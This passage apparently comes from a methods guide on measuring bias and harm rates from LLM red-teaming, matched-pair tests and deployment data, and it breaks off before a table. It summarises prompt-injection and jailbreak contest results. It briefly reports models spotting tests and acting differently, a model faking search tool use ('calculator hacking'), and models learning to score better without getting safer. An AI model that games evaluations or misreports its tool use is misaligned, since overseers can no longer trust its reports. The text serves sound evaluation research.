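Replies that are harmless individually can together show unequal treatment. Suppose researchers ask for one pitch per conversation, 1,000 for a man and 1,000 for a woman, and the model appeals to morale in 300 of the men's pitches and 600 of the women's. Few readers would object to any one pitch, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

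### Changing only the group cue

A *group cue* is anything that tells the model which group a request comes from or concerns, such as a name, a dialect or a stated nationality. The estimand for unequal treatment is the difference in outcome when only the cue changes:

difference = average over requests of [Pr(outcome with cue A) − Pr(outcome with cue B)]

The outcome might be a refusal, a factual error or a stereotyped suggestion. The requests should represent whatever the claim covers.

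Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) explain in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* why a single pair of replies is not enough to establish a stereotype. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to suggest projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, while varying the user's name. If women and men each get education projects half the time, a random pair of replies still has a 25% chance of looking like a stereotype, with education for the woman and engineering for the man, and a 25% chance of showing the reverse.

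Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of forward ones. If a is the share of women's replies about education and b is the share of men's, and the replies are independent, the result is

a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b

If a is 60% and b is 50%, the forward rate is 30%, the reverse rate is 20%, and the difference in the estimand is 10 percentage points. Counting only forward stereotypes would give 30%, which is three times too high.

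The ECE example also shows why a test needs many different requests. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the mix of replies became the same for both names.

### From a flagged transcript to a matched test

A crowd's transcripts are a good source of hypotheses. The Japanese example suggests that the model appeals to morale more often when the listener is a woman. Researchers can't test this hypothesis on the same transcript, because a participant selected it for showing the contrast. They need new requests, such as pitches about budgets or office moves, and should decide what counts as an appeal to morale before they see the replies.

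They then build *matched pairs*, requests that are identical except for the group cue. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) describes a test with eight versions of each request for advice, combining two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born or immigrant). *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a way to generate pairs in bulk. The method stores each stereotype as a trait and two groups, separately from any wording, so that a model can write many different requests about the same stereotype. People still had to correct some entries, including one whose trait was a vague phrase about identity when the original sentence was about drunk driving.

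Researchers can also make pairs from existing conversations. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes adding a cue to a call transcript, such as an agent's mention of a screen reader, then using a model to find and discard versions whose meaning has changed. If this removes more versions for one group than for another, the remaining pairs may no longer be representative, so researchers should report the number discarded for each group.

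One name per group isn't enough, because a name can also suggest age or social class. Eloundou and colleagues drew names at random from lists of 30 for gender and 320 for race and gender together. Dialects and languages are harder to vary without changing anything else. A translation can be more polite or more ambiguous than the original, so bilingual speakers should check each pair. A model may also do worse in Thai because it is less proficient in the language. Thai speakers still get worse service, but the developer would need a different remedy than for a stereotype.

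*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness in generative models, recommends controlling the random seed as well as pairing the prompts. But even with the same seed, once two replies differ by one word, the rest can differ too, so researchers still need to sample each version several times.

Evaluators should hide from the judge which group received each reply. When Eloundou and colleagues included this information, their model judge labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding the pairing and asking the judge to match the replies to the groups by stereotype, if one applied.

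### How many replies a test needs

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests from one group and 12% from another. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of replies needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ at 0.10 and p₂ at 0.12, this is 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 replies. Halving the gap between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples that number, and detecting the same relative difference takes far more replies when the outcome is rare.

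| Rates to tell apart | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | About 14,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.12% | About 430,000 |

These figures assume that replies are independent. Matched pairs can reduce the number of replies needed, just as testing two models on the same attacks does. If outcomes within a pair have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,900 pairs are enough to tell 10% from 12%. Testing several groups raises the number needed. With ten comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, it rises from 3,800 independent replies to about 6,500.

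Researchers can't reach these numbers by collecting many replies to a few requests. Suppose the effect of the cue varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A test with 38 requests then has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, even with 100 replies to each version, so it would usually fail to detect a 2-point gap across the wider population of requests.

### The Singapore challenge

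IMDA ran its 2024 event with Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers of the 2023 DEF CON challenge. The event brought together 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, including experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. According to the University of Tokyo, each team had five red teamers and one annotator. They tested three of four models, and the organisers hid the models' names.

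Red teamers had to write as ordinary users would, without tricks or hacking. A biased reply earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two prompts and one point if it took three, with bonuses for variety. The red teamers worked for two hours in English and two in a regional language. They flagged 2,209 replies, and the judges accepted 1,335 of them as biased.

| Type of bias | Accepted in English | Accepted in regional languages |
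|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Specific to one country, such as caste | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

IMDA concludes that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well in other languages than in English, but calls its findings indicative. The 18-point gap is too large to be chance if the flags were independent. Ruling out other causes is harder, because several things changed along with the language.

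The same red teamers did both parts, but they were free to write different prompts. The English part was scheduled first, so by the second part they had more practice and could reuse English prompts that had worked. They may also have written better prompts in their own language. IMDA staff judged the English replies, while each country's annotator judged those in its regional language. Suppose 58% of the flagged replies in each part were truly biased. If the English judges missed 15% of these and made no other errors, while the regional judges caught them all but also accepted 22% of the unbiased replies, the acceptance rates would be 49% for English and 67% for the regional languages.

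The rates are also shares of flagged replies, not of attempts, so they depend partly on how cautious people were about flagging.

Comparisons between regional languages are weaker still, because the red teamers, the judges and sometimes the models differed. IMDA reports that the models did much worse in regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi, but gives no counts for individual languages. But the University of Tokyo reports that the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India thought harmful replies were easier to get in English.

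The event shows that everyday-sounding requests can produce biased replies in English and eight other languages, and it provides many hypotheses to test. In one accepted case, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A model that always used one name from each group and assigned them at random would produce this combination in about one in six conversations. If the combination appeared in 300 of 600 new conversations, instead of the expected 100 or so, researchers would have good evidence of a stereotype.

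Singapore's next challenge, in January 2026, was better designed for comparing languages, although it tested for data leaks instead of bias. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries attempted the same seven tasks in English and a regional language. They had to extract a hidden piece of text, so success did not depend on a judge's opinion, and IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts. Attacks that exploit how a model processes unusual or encoded text succeeded 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. But attacks based on social or cultural norms succeeded less often in regional languages (26%) than in English (38%). Red teamers chose their own wording, so these gaps may partly reflect differences between the attacks. IMDA could address this by sending the same translated requests repeatedly in each language.

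### Matching attackers and raters to groups

Weidinger and colleagues came closer to a matched test in STAR, because they used randomly generated instructions to assign each red teamer a group to target. Red teamers who belonged to the targeted group made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of cases, compared with 29% for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Group members alone rated 59% of the conversations about hate speech or stereotypes, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both groups rated 17%. Across the two rules, group members found a violation in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 38% or 39% in the paper's tables but 30% in its text, which is hard to reconcile with the outsiders' rates of about 41% on each rule separately.

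Random assignment also let Weidinger and colleagues look for patterns across groups. They found no significant difference between races or between genders, but they did find differences between combinations of the two. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern no single conversation could have shown.

However, matching the raters makes comparisons between groups harder to interpret. If Black women rate the conversations about Black women and white men rate those about white men, a higher rate of harm for Black women could come from the model, the raters or both. Having several groups rate the same conversations would help separate these explanations. The conversations also differed in ways other than the target group, since each red teamer wrote their own. All the participants lived in the United States and worked in English, so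 the results may not apply to other countries or languages.

### Starting from ordinary requests

Eloundou and colleagues took the opposite approach, using real requests and changing only the user's name. Their private data contained 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT users, most from late 2023, which they sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story or creating a résumé. They used only the first message of each chat, which avoids the problems of replaying a whole conversation.

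They studied first-person fairness, which is fairness to the person using the chatbot. On random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model they tested. But the rate varied by task, and was above 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story. Across tasks, GPT-4o mini's reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as forward ones. If names had no effect, the two would be equally common, so this is good evidence that the effect was real, although rare.

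Eloundou and colleagues also looked for differences that nobody had specified in advance. A model compared a few pairs of replies at a time and suggested features that might differ, such as simpler language. It then checked each feature on a large set of replies, with a Bonferroni correction. With so many replies, a difference of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant even though people may not notice it. The model's judgments about simple language correlated only 0.48 with people's, so they treat these results as a proof of concept.

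The models are now old, but Eloundou and colleagues point out that researchers could apply the same method to any language model that takes the user's name into account.

The three designs detect different things:

| | Singapore challenge, 2024 | STAR | OpenAI's name study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Everyday-style requests written to reveal bias | Attacks aimed at randomly assigned groups | First messages from real chats |
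| What differs between groups | The requests, and often the judges | The assigned group, the conversation and usually the raters | Only the user's name |
| Best at finding | Local stereotypes | Groups the model treats worse under attack | Small average differences in how the model treats users |
| Likely to miss | How often a stereotype appears | Harms outside the assigned rules and groups | Stereotypes about other people, and groups that names don't signal |

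The 0.1% in OpenAI's study is the net effect of a user's name across random requests, while the 67% in Singapore is the share of replies already picked out as biased that a judge accepted, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Changing only the name on a request also leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about. If a model gives poor advice about a problem that mainly affects one group, changing the name won't reveal the harm, because the advice may be equally poor for everyone who asks.

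### What affected people notice

A test can only measure harms that someone thought to include, which is the best argument for involving affected people. IMDA based its early discussions on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used test of social biases in the United States. Its nine categories do not include caste, which the Indian team ranked as its top concern, or regions within a country, which at least half of the teams ranked among their top concerns. A test that looked only for prejudice against older people would also have missed the Vietnamese team's concern about prejudice against the young.

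Some harms are also hard to recognise without local knowledge. A Thai red teamer gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. A judge who did not know the idiom might have accepted the answer as correct.

Red-team transcripts can point to a possible harm without measuring it. Many red teamers in Singapore forced the model to choose between two groups, for example by asking which was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA suspects that the model sometimes just picked whichever group came first. Testing this would require asking each question in both orders. In another case, a red teamer flagged a reply that suggested cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. IMDA thinks this may have been reasonable advice, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

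These are good reasons to test the crowd's findings, but the test should still include affected people. Eloundou and colleagues compared their model judge with human raters, half from each of the two groups in question. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with average human ratings for gender stereotypes, but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic people. When agreement is that weak, a larger sample would make the result more precise but not a better measure of what people consider harmful.

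## From attack rates to harm in ordinary use

Reruns and matched tests measure how often a model fails on particular kinds of request. To estimate how often it causes harm in ordinary use, evaluators also need to know how often people make each kind of request, which red-team collections don't show.

### Traffic share times failure rate

Evaluators can divide all conversations into kinds, such as coding help, questions about medicines and attempts to get hate speech. The share of conversations that end in a harmful failure is then

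harm rate = sum over all kinds of (share of traffic × failure rate within that kind)

Red teaming can help to estimate the failure rate for hostile requests, but the traffic shares have to come from somewhere else.

Suppose a model has 100 million conversations. Users attack the model in 0.1% of them, or 100,000, and 5% of these attacks succeed, which makes 5,000 failures. The other 99.9 million conversations fail at a rate of one in 100,000, which adds about 1,000. The total is about 6,000 failures, or 0.006% of conversations. Applying the 5% attack success rate to all the conversations would give an estimate of 5 million failures.

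The table keeps both failure rates fixed and changes only the hostile share.

| Hostile share of conversations | Failures from hostile users | Failures from everyone else | Hostile users' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 50,000 | 990 | 98% |

The number of failures varies almost fiftyfold across the rows, although the model is the same in each. Hostile users and everyone else cause equal numbers of failures when 0.02% of conversations are hostile. Above that share, halving the attack success rate would prevent more failures than halving the failure rate on ordinary requests, and below it the reverse is true.

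The share of hostile use and the failure rate must use the same unit. An evaluator who counts hostile people instead of hostile conversations needs the chance that a person succeeds at least once across all their tries, which can be far higher than the rate per attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them on a single try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of that increase may come from errors in judging which answers were harmful.

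Severity can change which failures matter most. Suppose hostile users in the example get only an insult they asked for, counted as one unit of harm, while each failure in an ordinary conversation gives someone bad medical advice, counted as ten. The 5,000 hostile successes then cause 5,000 units of harm, and the 1,000 ordinary failures cause 10,000. But if one in 100 hostile successes instead gives real help with a serious crime, counted as 1,000 units, those 50 cases alone cause 50,000. These weights are value judgements, so reporting the number of failures at each level of severity is better than reporting a single weighted total.

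Some published extrapolations leave out traffic shares. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates each model's failure probability from 9,000 responses to 90 prompts, then multiplies it by the expected number of queries to predict incidents. It usefully repeats the calculation for several definitions of failure, but the result predicts incidents in real traffic only if real queries fail as often as those 90 prompts do.

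### No fixed conversion from attack rates

Evaluators cannot estimate the failure rate in ordinary use by dividing the attack success rate by a fixed number, such as 1,000, because the ratio between the two varies far too much in OpenAI's data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.4's results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. It also reports how often GPT-5.4 failed in ordinary ChatGPT conversations after its release.

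| Type of content | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

In real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as failures involving violence, although violence looked like a much bigger problem on the challenging prompts. The model also passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still failed on that topic in real use. The challenging prompts were not crowdsourced, but crowdsourced attacks would probably resemble ordinary requests even less, because OpenAI's prompts came from real users.

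Selected prompts are also an unreliable guide to whether a new model is better than the last one. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Results on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them. Three of the other six were for extremism, where every model scored zero on the prompts, so the results showed no change. In another, unsafe replies about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts while failures in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

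Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from tests. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. An attack rate measured in an obvious test may therefore not hold in real use, even for the same request.

### Importance weighting

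*Importance weighting* adjusts a collection to match real traffic. It uses the same arithmetic as weighting by type of participant, but the weights apply to requests:

weight = share of traffic / share of the collection

The estimated harm rate is the average of weight × outcome over all attempts, where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a collection of 10,000 attempts has the following mix.

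| Kind of request | Share of collection | Share of traffic | Weight | Failure rate in collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting passwords | 60% | 0.01% | 0.00017 | 10% |
| Getting insults | 39% | 0.09% | 0.0023 | 5% |
| Questions about medicines | 1% | 2% | 2 | 3% |
| Everything else | 0% | 97.9% | Undefined | Unknown |

The unweighted failure rate is 8%. The weighted estimate is 0.066%, over 90% of which comes from three failures among the 100 questions about medicines. The weighted estimate is probably still too high, because red teamers ask trickier questions about medicines than patients do.

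The other problem is that the collection has no examples of the requests in the bottom row, which make up 97.9% of traffic. They add nothing to the estimate, as if they never failed. If they fail once in 1,000 times, the true rate is about 0.16%, more than double the estimate. Averaging the weights over the collection is a useful check for this problem. The average is 1 if the collection covers all traffic, but here it is 0.021 because the collection covers only 2.1%.

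The method works well when researchers control the sampling. Angell and colleagues used it to measure how often a model gives a rare harmful reply to one fixed request. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. This required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model. The unsafe version must be able to produce every reply that the original can, which they ensured by methods such as mixing the two models' probabilities. They could calculate every weight exactly, but researchers can't do this for contest prompts because nobody knows the probability that a participant will write a particular prompt.

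Evaluators with access to real traffic can get the same benefit by oversampling risky conversations, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. Suppose a filter marks 1% of 100 million conversations as risky. Reviewers read 5,000 marked and 5,000 unmarked conversations, and find 100 failures in the marked sample and one in the unmarked sample. The estimate is 20,000 failures among the marked conversations and 19,800 among the unmarked ones. About half the estimated total comes from a single observed failure, and the true number among the unmarked conversations could plausibly be from about 500 to 110,000. But because the sample covers all the traffic, evaluators can at least see how uncertain the estimate is.

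### Estimating the rate from real conversations

Developers can also estimate the whole sum directly. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A model judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This method doesn't need separate traffic shares because the sample already has roughly the mix of requests that the new model will receive.

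They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its behaviour in use. For six of nine kinds of disallowed content, these forecasts were closer to the actual rates than ones based on the challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, however, they were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

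To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the test setup on its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live system. Changes in what users asked would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error. For the typical category, failure rates varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

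Even these figures come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and they exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly.

Researchers outside the company can try the same method on public chat logs. WildChat contains a million conversations, held between April 2023 and May 2024, from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting failure rates differed from the real ones by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. These estimates are much closer than anyone could get by applying a contest's success rate to ordinary traffic.

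But WildChat is a poor substitute for some kinds of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public log, has a similar limitation because its conversations come from a website where people try out and compare chatbots.

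Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a different kind of harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how likely the rest were to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. To protect privacy, researchers then read summaries of groups of conversations instead of individual transcripts. The results imply that about 76,000 in every 100 million conversations have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is 76 times the failure rate assumed for ordinary requests in the example above, and would add far more cases than the 5,000 successful attacks.

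The two numbers measure different things, though. "Severe potential" includes cases where the model confirms a delusion or makes up information, whether or not the user believes it. If the judge wrongly flagged even one conversation in 2,000, those errors would account for most of the rate. Still, a red-team contest would probably miss this harm, since it mostly affects people who aren't trying to make the model fail.

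Neither set of figures gives the hostile share of traffic, because OpenAI counted failures rather than hostile requests and the Anthropic study screened out conversations with malicious users. But a known failure rate does limit how large that share can be. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. If at least 5% of requests for such help succeed, at most 0.3% of replies can be answers to them. If only 1% succeed, the limit is 1.6%. Evaluators who can't measure the hostile share directly should therefore report the harm rate for a range of shares.

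### Field tests and red teaming on the same applications

NIST's ARIA pilot compared red teaming, field testing and a fixed list of prompts that testers sent to each application. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

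NIST published example scores for one application per scenario. The table shows the scores from annotators' answers about broken rules, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, but the scores within each row are comparable, and red teaming gave a higher score than field testing in every row. But on a broader measure that included testers' opinions, the television guide did worse in field testing (4.29) than in red teaming (3.55). The field testers rated it poorly, which suggests that ordinary use can reveal problems that attackers don't look for.

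The scores can't serve as base rates. Annotators annotated only 508 conversations in the pilot, and NIST also counted withholding permitted information, such as a plot summary without spoilers, as a violation. Field testers knew they were taking part in a test and worked on assigned types of task. A larger field test could measure failure rates within each task, but evaluators would still need real usage data to know how common the tasks are.

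### When ordinary requests look like attacks

Many test sets mix ordinary and adversarial prompts in proportions their designers chose. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about US elections. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, wrote 15 generic and five adversarial prompts for each of ten states, in both English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. The generic prompts imitated voters' questions about when, where and how to vote.

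A quarter of the prompts are adversarial. Suppose a chatbot gives bad answers to 4% of generic prompts and 20% of adversarial ones. Its overall rate on the set is then 8%. If only 1% of voters' real questions are like the adversarial prompts, the rate for voters is about 4.2%. The language mix matters in the same way, since half the prompts are in Spanish. Reporting a separate rate for each type of prompt lets readers weight the rates by their own traffic.

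An adversarial prompt can be hard to assign to one share. ISD based its adversarial prompts on past controversies and disputed claims. Someone trying to spread a false claim might send such a prompt, but so might a voter who had heard the claim and wanted to check it.

In the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, participants tried to get unsafe pictures from image generators with harmless-looking prompts that a safety filter would be unlikely to catch (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024). One example asked for a person sleeping in a pool of red paint, which can produce an image that looks like a corpse. Another, in Yoruba, asked for a child playing with ketchup on the floor, which a parent could request with no bad intentions.

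Such findings matter more for ordinary use than elaborate attacks do, because even a small failure rate on common requests can harm many people. But we can't tell how many from the challenge, because participants saw up to 12 images for each prompt and submitted only the prompts that produced a violation. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to find similar requests in real traffic, count them, and generate images for a random sample. They would also need to cover different regions, since over 70% of first-round participants were in North America or Europe and none were in Africa. A second round aimed at sub-Saharan Africa added about 3,000 examples, including prompts that mixed English with local languages.

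### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI therefore distinguishes simulation, which represents risks above a certain prevalence, from traditional tests, which can target behaviour that almost never occurs in deployment.

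Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose using near misses to forecast rare failures. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, even if it usually refuses. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

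−log Q(n) = c × n^(−a)

where c and a are constants. They estimate both from the ten riskiest test queries by fitting a straight line to −log(−log p).

For example, suppose Q(100) is 10^(−6) and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula is based on the assumption that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. Q(10,000) is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and Q(100,000) is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. A model that looked almost perfectly safe on 1,000 queries would be expected to fail fairly often on some of the queries it receives in a larger deployment.

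Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. They also used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across a whole deployment, with an average error of a factor of 20.

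These experiments went up to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so a forecast from contest attacks applies to more attacks of the same kind, not to the public's requests.

A later test had worse results. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

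They explain that the forecast can fail badly when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a forbidden request, a test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the other prompts reveal little about how the model handles the rare kind, no formula can recover the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned models to make their worst failures easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, but they caution that a model could learn to score better without becoming safer.

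Wording is another difficulty. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without adding any attack technique, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They could still forecast average and worst-case risk on new queries from their estimates for individual queries. This is encouraging, but it again requires test queries that resemble the new ones.

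### When a contest's success rate is an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call the success rates in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than most real attackers do. The lack of outer filters also made attacks easier. But the true rate can be higher.

Real attackers may succeed more often than the Arena's rate, which averages over every attempt, including those by beginners and the early drafts of attacks that later worked. A criminal can develop an attack privately and send out only the finished version. Suppose that agents read a billion emails and web pages a day and that one in 100,000 contains an attack. If 0.5% of these 10,000 attacks succeed, as in the competition against Claude Opus 4.5, there are 50 successes a day. If the attackers use only tested attacks that work half the time, as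 in the reruns, there are 5,000 successes a day.

Real attackers may also have more turns or more tries. They might send a follow-up email after seeing what the agent did, or send the same attack to thousands of agents and need only one to fail.

The Arena's definition of success also leaves out some harm, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met other criteria, such as concealment. If an agent deletes a file or sends money to a stranger, the user suffers a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice the 8.5% that counted as successful attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the attempts that produced the harmful action also met the other criteria.

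Finally, an average attack success rate over all types of agent can understate the rate for one type. When Gemini 2.5 Pro operated a computer screen, 16.2% of attack attempts succeeded, nearly double its overall rate.

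## A worked audit of the 2023 DEF CON challenge

The Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in August 2023 is a good event to audit because its organisers published detailed totals and drew general conclusions from them. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges on models from eight developers, and the platform hid the models' identities. These models are long out of date, so their success rates only illustrate the method.

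Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the organisers' transparency report. ITPro Today reported that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, while Axios's *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* described the attackers as winning.

### Reconciling the counts

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. Judges therefore accepted 42.3% of submissions, or 15.5% of all conversations (the figure Axios gives). Conversations averaged 9.4 messages, about half of them from the participant, so participants wrote roughly 30 messages for each accepted submission.

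The slides also give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which doesn't match the counts beside it. With 2,702 acceptances, that rate would require about 5,953 submissions, 431 fewer than the slides list. The slides don't explain the difference, but judges may not yet have graded 431 submissions, or the organisers may have averaged the rates for the 21 challenges without weighting them. The slides also give 3.82 conversations per user, although 17,469 conversations divided by 2,244 users is 7.8.

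The transparency report's executive summary, which OODA Loop reprints, gives no number of submissions, and a later analysis of the data does not resolve the mismatch. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used a public copy with 6,399 records after cleaning. That is close to the number of submissions and far below the number of conversations, so the copy probably leaves out most of what participants chose not to submit. A success rate per attempt calculated from it would be much too high.

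Counting the accepted, rejected and ungraded submissions in the complete records would settle the question. Without that count, 42.3% is the better figure to quote, because readers can check it against the two published totals.

Other accounts misreport the totals. ITPro Today describes the 2,702 accepted submissions as all the submissions. Applying the printed 45.39% to that number would give about 1,230 successes, less than half the real total. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, reports more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 challenges, but only six challenges had at least 1,000 conversations.

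The number of people is also uncertain. The slides call the 2,244 users "individual participants", but the organisers had promised not to link repeat visits, so someone who came back may have been counted twice.

### Judges, participants and lost time

A judge can check a credit card number against the hidden one, but other challenges required judges to form an opinion. In one, participants had to get a model to say that some group of people was less "valuable" than others. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted.

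The organisers knew grading would be difficult. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes a rehearsal at Howard University in July 2023, where one person could do the initial sorting but final grades needed more than one grader. Sven Cattell, who wrote the recap, could not grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background they required. An auditor should therefore have several people regrade a random sample from each challenge, including rejected submissions, and report how often the graders agree.

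The three winning accounts had 58 accepted submissions between them, or 2% of the total, so a few people did not dominate the event as they did the online Arena contests. If each person had eight conversations and outcomes from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.35, and the margin of error around the 15.5% would be about 0.6 percentage points. Repeat visits and uneven contributions would widen the margin somewhat, but random error is a minor problem compared with the selection of goals and submissions.

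Some participants also lost part of their 50 minutes. *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), by a maintainer of the testing platform, reports slow responses for two and a half hours on the first day and a later network outage of about 15 minutes. These problems, more than the model's behavior, may explain why some conversations ended without a success.

### Faulty arithmetic and excuses for human rights abuses

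The table combines the acceptance rates in ITPro Today with the number of conversations on the slides.

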